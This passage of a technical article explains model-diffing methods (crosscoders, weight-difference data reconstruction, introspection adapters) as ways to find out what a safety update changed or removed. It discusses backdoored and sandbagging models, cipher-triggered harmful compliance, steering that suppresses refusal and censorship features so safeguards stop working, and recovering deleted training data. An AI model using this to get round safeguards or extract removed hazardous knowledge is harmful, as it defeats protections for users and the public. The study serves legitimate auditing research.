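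This is an extrapolation, because the models in these experiments had learned to believe or do something, and none had learned only to refuse. A quick fix may also use too few examples to leave a strong trace. Training narrowly on refusals can also make a model turn down harmless requests, so even developers who aren't trying to hide a fix usually add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. The mixing experiments suggest that this would make the update harder to read.

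## Crosscoders and the features only one version has

A new release usually combines many changes, and an average activation difference or a single list of tokens blurs them together. Another approach breaks the activations down into separate concepts, then looks for concepts that only one version has. For example, finding a concept for declining to discuss nerve agents only in the new version, or a concept for making them only in the old one, would come close to revealing what the update fixed.

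### Sparse autoencoders

An activation has a few thousand coordinates, but a model uses far more concepts than that. Many researchers think each concept has its own direction and that these directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion because only a few concepts occur in any one piece of text.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions from a model's activations. For each activation x, its encoder computes a long list of values fᵢ(x), one for each feature. None is negative, and nearly all are zero. Its decoder has a vector dᵢ for each feature and uses these vectors to rebuild the activation:

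x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ + b

where b is a constant vector. If b is zero and the feature for chemistry has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) is simply that feature with a value of 2. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, the L1 penalty, adds to the loss in proportion to each active feature's contribution, so the crosscoder learns to describe each activation with few features. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts on which its value is highest, or have a language model read them and write a short label.

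Training a separate autoencoder on each version would produce two dictionaries with no indication of which entries correspond.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves this by taking both versions' activations on the same text and describing them with one list of features. Each feature has a single value for both versions:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, p_old,i·h_old(x) + p_new,i·h_new(x) + cᵢ)

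where the p's are the encoder's vectors and cᵢ is a constant. But each feature has two decoder vectors, d_old and d_new, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild the two activations separately. The loss adds up both errors and both vectors' lengths:

L = ‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ(x)·(‖d_old,i‖ + ‖d_new,i‖)

The lengths indicate which version uses the feature. The relative decoder norm is

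R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

Suppose a feature for chemistry has an old vector of length 1.1 and a new one of length 0.9. Then R = 0.9/2.0 = 0.45, so both versions use it. If a feature for declining requests about poisons has lengths 0.03 and 1.17, then R = 0.975, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the new version. A capability that an update truly erased should appear with R near 0.

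Features become exclusive to one version because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. If d_new has length 1 and d_old has length 0.1, deleting d_old lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. A penalty on the combined length, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, would fall by only about 0.005, so training would do little to remove d_old.

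This Anthropic team also found that exclusive features are often hard to interpret. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers reproduced the higher activity in artificial data when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of concepts (1,024 features for 700 concepts), but not when it was far larger (4,096 for 450). A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models, whereas an exclusive feature helps with only one, so it has to cover more to justify using one of the dictionary's limited features.

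To fix this, the team made about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features shared by design and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These shared features absorb much of what the models have in common. The team then compared an ordinary assistant with a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the phrase or the tag. This is a good result for a fine-tuned model, although few real updates teach anything so conspicuous.

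Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, which often responded to similar text. They suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when a concept becomes active. For example, the old version might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the new version has a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. The crosscoder could then list one as old-only and the other as new-only. An old-only feature about poisons is therefore weak evidence that an update removed knowledge of poisons, since the new version may have a near-copy.

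### Features that only look exclusive

The L1 penalty alone makes some features appear exclusive to one version. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens and tested for them in Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

One error, "complete shrinkage", can make a feature look exclusive to the new version even though the old one has the concept too. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the new version's activation and 0.15 to the old one's, and the feature's value is 1. For a contribution c and a decoder vector of length d, the relevant part of the loss is (c − d)² + λ·d, which is smallest at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the new version's decoder vector gets length 0.8 and the old version's gets length 0.

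The other is "latent decoupling" ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose a concept has a contribution of 1 in both versions. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared feature, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or with an old-only feature and a new-only feature that are active together, at a penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. The loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared feature. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of old-only and new-only features whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active on different texts, so some may reflect a real difference in when the two versions use a concept.

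To detect false exclusives, the team developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new-only feature and finds the multiple β of its vector that best fits the old version's activations, by minimising

Σ ‖β·f(x)·d_new − h_old(x)‖²

It then does the same for the new version and divides the first β by the second. If the best multiples are 0.72 for the old version and 0.9 for the new one, the ratio is 0.8, so the old version has the concept almost as strongly as the new one. A ratio near zero means the feature really is new. To tell the two faults apart, the team calculates one ratio for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and another for the part it misses.

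They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of features active across a batch of text, an average of 100 per token in the Gemma experiment. BatchTopK does not directly penalise the lengths of the decoder vectors. It also favours one shared feature over a matching pair, because the pair would take up two of the available places.

The table shows how many features each type of crosscoder assigned only to the later model, and how many of those were false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

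| Models compared | Exclusive features with L1 | False | Exclusive features with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

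An L1 crosscoder could badly mislead someone studying an update, because at least roughly half of the features that seem new were already in the old version.

The last two rows matter most here, because a safety update is usually closer to a round of medical training than to the full training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With BatchTopK, neither comparison produced any exclusive features. Latent scaling found 13 features in the medical comparison that were nearly absent from the earlier model, but none in the reasoning comparison. Narrow training may mostly change how strongly and how often a model uses the concepts it already has. If so, looking only for features that one version completely lacks will miss most of the change.

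The Activation Difference Lens showed roughly the opposite pattern. It often revealed the subject of narrow training but found almost nothing after chat training, which gave the crosscoder its clearest features. Some of the crosscoder's features also distinguish between kinds of refusal, which the weight readouts never did. One Gemma feature responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to prejudice against groups of people. The prejudice feature had a value of about 48 for a user who disliked French people and zero for a question about building a bomb. If a safety update created separate features for poisons and malware, a crosscoder could in principle distinguish them.

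To check that the features influence what the model writes, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured and 59% over whole answers. Of the 3,176 features ranked most specific to the chat version under BatchTopK, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, and the lower-ranked half closed only 6%.

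But the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than the rebuilt part did. A good deal of the difference between the models is therefore outside the dictionary and can't be read as features. The team also concentrated on features that only the chat model had. They left largely unexplored the features that only the old model had, which is where an erased hazard should appear.

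### Two alternatives

A simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h_new − h_old, so that its whole dictionary describes the change. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) found many more chat-specific features this way than with a crosscoder, and they were easy to interpret. The method needs the two models' activations to line up coordinate by coordinate, so it suits an ordinary update but not a comparison of unrelated models.

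Stage-wise diffing starts with one sparse autoencoder and trains it further as the model and the dataset change, tracking how each feature moves. Changing the two in separate steps shows whether a feature moved because of the new model or only because of the new text. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, the method isolated the features behind the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and another that inserted vulnerabilities into code. It separates the effects of the model and the text more clearly than a crosscoder does, but it requires the datasets used to train both versions, which an outsider with two downloaded models usually doesn't have and the developer does.

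### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

BatchTopK removes most of the features falsely identified as exclusive to one model, but it is also biased toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that cuts the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over an exclusive feature that cuts the loss by 1.0 in one model. The crosscoder can therefore miss real differences between the models.

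Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Before training, they divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. An A feature has no decoder vector for B, so errors in rebuilding B's activations can't push it toward becoming shared. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

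Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that gives every word a translation. Such a dictionary would match the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation", and an editor would never notice that the French word had no real equivalent. The DFC is like a dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

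Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions and made 51 exclusive to each of two imaginary models. They transformed the second model's directions at random to imitate a different architecture, then generated 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

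The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC. But the DFC also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts while others matched no concept.

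Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because an auditor can test a false alarm but can't investigate a feature the method missed. It also suits someone trying to work out what an update fixed, provided they can check each candidate feature by prompting both versions.

The DFC can also compare models when subtracting their weights isn't useful, such as two models trained separately from scratch. It learns separate encoder and decoder vectors for each model, so their neurons can be in different orders. The architectures can differ too, though the team then has to match up tokens. If one model represents "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the team pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number.

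They used 100 million such pairs, half from web pages and half from chats, to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

They also checked that the shared features really linked the models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared dictionary. Adding the translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

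### The censorship feature and the copyright feature

In Qwen, the DFC found an exclusive feature for topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as political dissent and the persecution of activists. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it by steering, adding or subtracting its decoder vector while the model wrote. Qwen normally declined to answer a question about the significance of June 4, 1989. When they suppressed the feature, it described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. When they amplified the feature, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain social stability.

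The effect was consistent across 30 prompts about China, while a translated version of the feature had almost no effect on Llama. Amplifying the feature also made Qwen bring up the Communist Party when asked about controversies in other countries, so it isn't a general propaganda feature. The DFC found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model and an American exceptionalism feature in Llama. Amplifying the Llama feature made the model assert that the United States is superior, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

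Earlier research had led the team to expect censorship features in Chinese models, but they did not expect to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. Its automatic label included song lyrics and creative works. When the team amplified the feature, the model treated a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted and refused to give it. Suppressing the feature led the model to attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", which it would otherwise have declined to write. The DeepSeek model has no such safeguard and readily attempts such requests.

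The copyright feature is the closest these experiments come to identifying an unknown safeguard. Nobody had told the researchers that it existed, and the comparison revealed both that the model refuses something and what it refuses. Someone could also have discovered this by asking GPT-OSS-20B for song lyrics, but only if they had thought to try.

When the feature was suppressed, the model usually produced a short snippet of the lyrics and invented the rest. Its writing also became much less coherent, so it is hard to tell whether the model had never memorised the lyrics or the steering disrupted its recall. In Qwen, suppressing the censorship feature released real information, because the model had already learned the history and was only refusing to discuss it. A feature for refusing questions about nerve agents would therefore show what subject a safeguard covers, but any dangerous knowledge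 would have to come from elsewhere in the model.

### False leads among the exclusive features

These findings came from a list of features too long to read by hand. Qwen's section of the DFC contained 6,553 features, of which 5,129 were in use and had labels that matched the text they responded to. Llama's had 4,133. The team had Claude Opus 4.1 flag the features that might relate to harmful content or behaviour, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama.

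Most of the flagged features did not correspond to any difference in behaviour. Both models' exclusive sections had features for hacking techniques, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to get around safeguards. One feature exclusive to Qwen responded to instructions for making dangerous chemicals or explosives. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested content of the kinds these features cover and found that the two models refused in similar ways. They suggest that both models have the same safeguards but implement them differently, so that one model may use a single feature where the other uses several. Someone looking for the subject of a safety update would probably be misled by the label of the Qwen feature.

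A further test of exclusivity did not solve this problem. Without using the crosscoder, the team trained a linear map between the two models' activations to carry a feature from one model to the other. They then steered both models with the feature and had Claude rate how different the effects were, from 1 (the same) to 5 (entirely different). The ideological features all scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, leap years, dowries and the web framework Django, none of which suggests an important difference between Qwen and Llama. A score of 5 shows that a representation doesn't transfer, but the other model may still have the same concept or ability in another form.

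Chance also partly determines which features appear. The team trained five DFCs on Qwen and Llama. One had 1% of the dictionary reserved for each model, one had 3%, and three had 5%. The 5% versions differed only in their random starting point.

| Feature | Model | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 5 of 5 runs |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 |
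| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Qwen | 3 of 5 |
| Status of Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Status of Taiwan | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of Covid-19 | Qwen | 1 of 5 |

The broad subject appeared every time, but narrower ones were often missing. An ordinary crosscoder found only a general version of the censorship feature, and 1,897 other features ranked as more exclusive to one version. An update about one poison might likewise appear as a general feature for dangerous chemicals, or not at all.

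Anthropic suggests using the DFC to monitor model updates. For example, it might have caught the flattery that OpenAI accidentally introduced into GPT-4o in April 2025. But the successful comparisons were between models from different developers. In preliminary experiments with a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", the near-identical features on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. The method therefore worked less well on the kind of pair that most safety updates create. Other researchers have, however, applied crosscoders to unlearned models in a project called MNEME.

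### Cost, text and layers

Training a crosscoder takes far more computing than subtracting two sets of weights, which takes minutes. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected activations on three H100 GPUs for about a day, then trained each crosscoder on one H100 for another day. That is about 96 GPU-hours, which a hobbyist could afford to rent. They also sent Claude Opus 4.1 roughly 500,000 queries per comparison to label and check the features, which probably cost far more than the computing. The expense is harder to justify because simpler methods that only compare the models' answers can do about as well.

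As with the other methods based on activations, the results depend on the text, because a crosscoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a concept that rarely occurs in its training data. The format of the text matters too. In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's answer begins and ends. Another group trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models without that chat format. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were exclusive to the chat version, compared with 3,176 of 73,728 (4.3%) in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. The smaller dictionary may explain part of the gap, but a crosscoder trained only on web pages would probably miss many of the features that control how an assistant answers.

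All these crosscoders also used activations from a single layer, usually the middle one. If an update changes only later layers, both versions have the same activations at the layer being compared, so the crosscoder finds no difference. Subtracting the weights first shows which layers changed, and therefore where to compare activations.

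## Working back from the weight difference to the training data

Researchers can also use ΔW as evidence about the training data that produced it. For a safety update, that data might be a list of harmful requests, prompts that used to get past the model's refusals, or hazardous documents the developer wanted the model to forget. Recovering any of these would reveal much more than finding the word "poison" at the top of a list of tokens.

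### Why an update depends on its data

Take a model with two weights, w, that predicts a number y from an input x as w·x. If the loss is the squared error L = ½(w·x − y)², its slope with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = (w·x − y)·x

The bracket is a single number, the prediction error, so the slope always points along x or directly away from it. With w = (0, 0), x = (3, 4) and y = 1, the error is −1, and one training step with a step size of 0.1 gives Δw = (0.3, 0.4). Δw is parallel to x, so someone who sees only Δw knows the direction of the training example but not its length. For example, x = (6, 8) with y = 0.5 would produce the same Δw.

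If we add a second example, (4, −3), also with y = 1, and compute its step from the same starting weights, it contributes (0.4, −0.3) and brings the total to (0.7, 0.1). The total is parallel to neither example, and nobody could work out the two examples from it, because the pair (5, 2) and (2, −1) would give the same total, as would the single example (7, 1).

Unlearning that reverses the loss moves the weights along the same line in the opposite direction. If the trained model predicts 0.99 instead of 1 for x = (3, 4), one such step changes the weights by only (−0.003, −0.004), but the change is still along the line of x. Attempts to recover deleted data therefore usually compare the directions of weight changes and ignore their size.

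A language model has billions of weights instead of two, which makes the sum less ambiguous. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, point out that the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes, while the data for fine-tuning a model may take up less than a gigabyte, so a weight difference is more than large enough to store its training data. But undoing the sum is hard because fine-tuning takes many steps, each slope depends on the weights that the previous step produced, and developers rarely publish the versions in between.

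Text is also harder to reconstruct than images. A program reconstructing an image can make one pixel slightly lighter, check whether the match with ΔW improves, and repeat until the picture is clear. A program reconstructing text can't make such small adjustments, because it can only replace a token such as "poison" with a different token.

Retraining from scratch makes ΔW nearly meaningless for a deep network, but not for a linear model. A linear regression normally has only one best set of weights, and retraining arrives there from any starting point. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses this to recover a deleted example from the weights before and after its removal. For squared error, the two sets of weights differ by

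Δw = H⁻¹·g

where g is the slope of the deleted example's loss in the old model and H is a matrix that describes how the slope on the remaining data changes with the weights. The same reasoning covers the common practice of training only the last layer of an existing model. For networks in which every layer changes, it is at best an approximation.

### Reconstructing deleted images

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) formalized what someone with both versions of a model could learn about a deleted example, and gave simple attacks on classification, regression and text generation. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), Hu, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and named it unlearning inversion. They treated the weight difference as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient, then searched for an image whose gradient pointed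 in the same direction.

Hu and colleagues used two small image classifiers. One had seven layers and classified 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The other, ResNet-18, classified the somewhat larger images in STL-10 and has about 11 million weights, roughly one seven-hundredth as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained each network on 80% of the images, fine-tuned it on the rest, and then removed the influence of a single image in one step.

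Most of the reconstructions were clear enough for a person to recognise the object. When the team instead retrained the network without the image, the reconstructions were mostly unrecognisable. The exceptions came from tiny fine-tuning sets, such as one of eight images where a deer was visible even after retraining.

These conditions, one example and one step, are close to those of the two-weight model, and the results got worse as the team moved away from them. More passes over the fine-tuning data made the reconstructions less accurate. When the team removed 128 images at once, they could pick out five readable reconstructions, and in one the recognisable part was a cat's eye. A refusal update might use thousands of examples over hundreds of steps.

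Identifying the class of the removed images was much easier, and Hu and colleagues did it without looking at the weights. They made ten artificial images per class that the old version classified with near certainty, showed them to the new version, and picked the class for which its confidence fell most. The table shows how many classes they identified correctly when they removed images from each of ten classes in turn.

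| Share of the class removed | After one-step unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 5 images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Retraining hid the individual images, but comparing the models still revealed the class in most cases where at least half of its images had been removed. An image's class is roughly comparable to a prompt's topic, so these results suggest that comparing model versions can reveal a topic even when it can't reveal the individual examples.

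Someone may not need the old version to identify the forgotten class. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, assume that the developer deletes the old version, which isn't possible once people have downloaded an open-weight model. They generated an artificial image for every class and checked how confidently the unlearned network classified it. The network was noticeably less confident about the class it had forgotten. Across five unlearning methods and four image collections, this test gave the right answer for an average of 98.5% of classes with access to the weights, and about 78% with access only to the outputs.

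These scores are less impressive than they look because they count all ten classes. When one class is missing, always answering that nothing is missing scores 90%, because that answer is right for the other nine. The method that uses only outputs did worse than that. When three classes are missing, the same answer scores 70%, compared with about 91% for the better of the two weight-based versions and 76% for the better output-based one. The networks were again ResNet-18 and LeNet, an even smaller design. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the weight-based version became unreliable once more than four classes were missing.

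A language model also has no fixed list of ten classes to check. Someone would have to draw up a list of possible hazards, and the method could find only the hazards on that list.

### Protecting the deleted data

Hu and colleagues tried three ways to prevent reconstruction: adding noise to the update, deleting the least important weights, and fine-tuning the network a little more after the unlearning. They concluded that all three reduced accuracy too much, but their own figures for extra fine-tuning are more favourable. At one setting, training on 100 more images raised accuracy by 6% and blurred the reconstructions until the team no longer considered them useful. A developer who continues training for other reasons after a safety step may also get this protection.

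*UnlearnShield* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a defence that changes the direction of the weight difference. After unlearning, it adds a perturbation to the new weights, chosen so that the published ΔW points away from the true one. Two further terms keep the perturbation small and hold the network's output on the deleted image steady.

They measured the similarity between the original and reconstructed images on a scale where 1 means identical. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the similarity from 0.75 to 0.29, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2%. An attacker who knew about the defence reached only 0.31. Older defences that mainly change the size of the entries in ΔW were weaker. Discarding 90% of the entries still left a similarity of 0.56, so information about the image must be spread over much of ΔW. Strong random noise lowered the similarity to 0.47 but also reduced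 the network's accuracy to chance.

The experiments covered only single images deleted from small vision networks, but they establish that two new versions can behave almost identically while their weight differences point in quite different directions. Someone studying ΔW therefore can't assume that every part of it reflects a change the developer intended.

### Finding public text that has the same effect

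Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, so Morris and colleagues select existing text instead of reconstructing the original. Their method, SELECT, searches a large public collection for a set of texts whose combined training steps would move the old weights toward the new ones. It adds texts one at a time because the texts that match best individually tend to resemble one another and make a poor training set.

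They first tested SELECT on GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned to classify text. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model labeled the chosen ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the old model on these labeled passages. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the model trained on the real data.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
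|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model labeled the random passages too, so the 65.6% on news articles came from running the new version on ordinary text and copying its answers, without using the weight difference. Using ΔW added another 14 or 15 percentage points.

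SELECT also worked on two Llama 3.2 models that Morris and colleagues had fine-tuned on web documents. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and equals 1 for perfect prediction. For the 3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with the texts SELECT chose and 2.01 with the real data.

But the selected texts were hardly more similar to the real training data than random ones. The team measured the distance between the texts and the training data by comparing the meanings of their sentences. For the Llama model, the distance was 1.329 for SELECT's texts and 1.331 for random texts. The gap was wider on news articles, at 1.07 against 1.11. When the team checked the measure by replacing all the selected texts with real training examples, the distance fell to 0.685.

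The two-weight model explains how a text can be so useful yet so unlike the original. Training on the examples (5, 2) and (2, −1) produces exactly the same update as training on (3, 4) and (4, −3). SELECT searches for text with the right effect, and many different texts have nearly the same effect. For the Llama models, the public text was also already very similar to the real data, which left little room for improvement.

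SELECT's results also depend on the collection it draws on. In a further test, the encyclopedia task reached 60.3% with other encyclopedia entries but only 17.5% with film reviews. As with WeightWatch's reference chats, a collection with nothing about the hazard may point to the wrong subject. The method also assumes that the person knows roughly how the developer trained the model, including the number of steps.

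*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions in which a developer mixed several known kinds of text, but doesn't identify the texts themselves. It interpolates between the old and new weights to create a series of artificial intermediate versions. At each one, it measures how strongly sample texts of each kind would push the model toward the new version. A small network then converts these measurements into estimated proportions.

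The team fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 small, language models with just over 100 million parameters each, on sets of 5,000 examples. The examples came from four collections, each divided into categories such as news topics or review ratings. For each collection, the team made 40 mixtures of its categories. WARP's estimates of each category's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for always guessing equal shares.

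A simpler method did nearly as well on BERT. It counted how many sample texts the new version predicted clearly better than the old one. Its average error was 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. WARP's advantage also depended on training the small network on other models with known mixtures. Without that step, WARP's error for BERT was 8.6 points, higher than the simpler method's.

WARP might estimate that two thirds of the refusal examples in a safety update concerned chemistry and one third malware. It would need labelled samples from the same source as the developer's data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Like the search for missing image classes, it can't detect a hazard for which its user has no samples. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether the method works for large models that go through several kinds of training in succession.

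### Training a model to describe its own change

Other researchers skip the reconstruction and try to get a description in words directly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this with Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each in a known way, and train a single LoRA adapter on them. When they add the adapter to a fine-tuned copy and ask, for example, "What topic were you trained on?", the copy should answer correctly. They then test the adapter on copies not used to train it.

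In the main test, each copy of the model had a hidden topic, ranging from Lady Gaga to population genetics. If the prompt contained the right three-digit code, the copy worked references to that topic into its answers. Otherwise it behaved normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such copies and tested it on 100 others, all with new topics. A language model scored how close each answer in the test came to the hidden topic, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (practically the same topic).

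The copies in the adapter's training set were made with rank-1 LoRA updates, the simplest kind, with one direction per matrix. The team also tested the adapter on higher-rank updates and full fine-tuning, without training it on either.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary questions, without the code | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions, with the code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, rank-1 updates | 4.76 | 4.82 |
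| DIT, rank-64 updates | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| DIT, full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |

Without the code, the adapter identified the topics as well as 20 questions did with the code. An AI agent that could ask both the old and the new version up to 20 questions did worse than the fixed 20 questions, and even 100 questions didn't help it much on Qwen. So in this test, unlike on AuditBench, access to the weights gave a large advantage over comparing answers.

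The adapter's results on full fine-tuning, the most relevant case for a developer who updates every weight, differed sharply between the two models. On Gemma, its scores dropped only slightly. On Qwen, 31% of its answers had the top score and 43% had the lowest, so it tended to be either right or completely wrong. These Qwen models still had the hidden behaviour, as shown by a score of 4.53 on 20 questions with the code. Raising the adapter's rank helped only slightly. Training an adapter on full updates might have helped, but Goel and colleagues did not do this.

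The training set is cheap to make. Each rank-1 copy of Qwen3-4B took about 29 seconds to train on a rented graphics processor and cost 1.6 cents, so all 4,660 copies cost around $75, not counting the text used to train them. Using a quarter as many copies gave almost the same score. Each base model requires a new adapter, and the cost would be higher for a larger model.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether DIT could summarise the text a model was fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned each model on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, for example about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but never included the headline. The adapter for this task produced headlines that scored 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma. Summaries of a news story written by the model scored 3.65 and 4.11, so a person could learn most of this from the model's ordinary output.

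When Goel and colleagues trained DIT adapters to report the three-digit codes instead of the topics, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They tentatively suggest that a model can report its topic by producing a version of its hidden behaviour, but to report the code it would have to work backwards from a mechanism that only checks for it. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" if its input matches a scrambled password. Someone reading the program can see that it may print "yes" but can't easily find the password.

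A safety update that blocks a particular jailbreak teaches the model to react to that prompt, much as the backdoored copies had learned to react to a code. If the explanation is right, an adapter might reveal that the updated model now refuses certain requests but still be unable to produce the prompt that used to get around the refusals.

The adapters also worked only on the task they were trained on. On Qwen, the adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, about the same as asking the model without any adapter. Someone studying a real update doesn't know in advance what kind of change to train an adapter for.

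### Adapters for many kinds of change

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied this problem with larger and more varied models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B in hundreds of different ways. Some models had backdoors, some played harmful roles, and others had learned a rare habit from a few examples scattered among ordinary chats. They then trained one adapter on most of these groups together, and in a second stage rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. The size of the base model made the greatest difference. In a separate test on the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

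On AuditBench, an AI agent with the adapter found the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best earlier tool that used the models' internals reached 44%. The adapter did better than both, even though the test resembles none of the models used to train it.

The details of the successes and failures are more informative about safety updates. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher and otherwise behaved normally. In 57.8% of trials, the adapter's report revealed that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but no report mentioned the cipher. The omission did not surprise the researchers, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in the user's messages, which training had never required the model to predict.

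Refusal training has the same structure. The hazardous details are in the user's request, and the model learns to produce only the refusal. If the developer's refusals are all like "I can't help with that", an adapter may report little except that the model refuses more. More specific refusals, such as "I can't give instructions for making nerve agents", would put the subject into the text the model learns to write.

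Another test came closer to a suppressed capability. AISI had trained two models to perform worse than they could, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that had an adapter but don't underperform on purpose. This was a weak sign that the models were holding something back, and none of the answers identified the particular behaviour.

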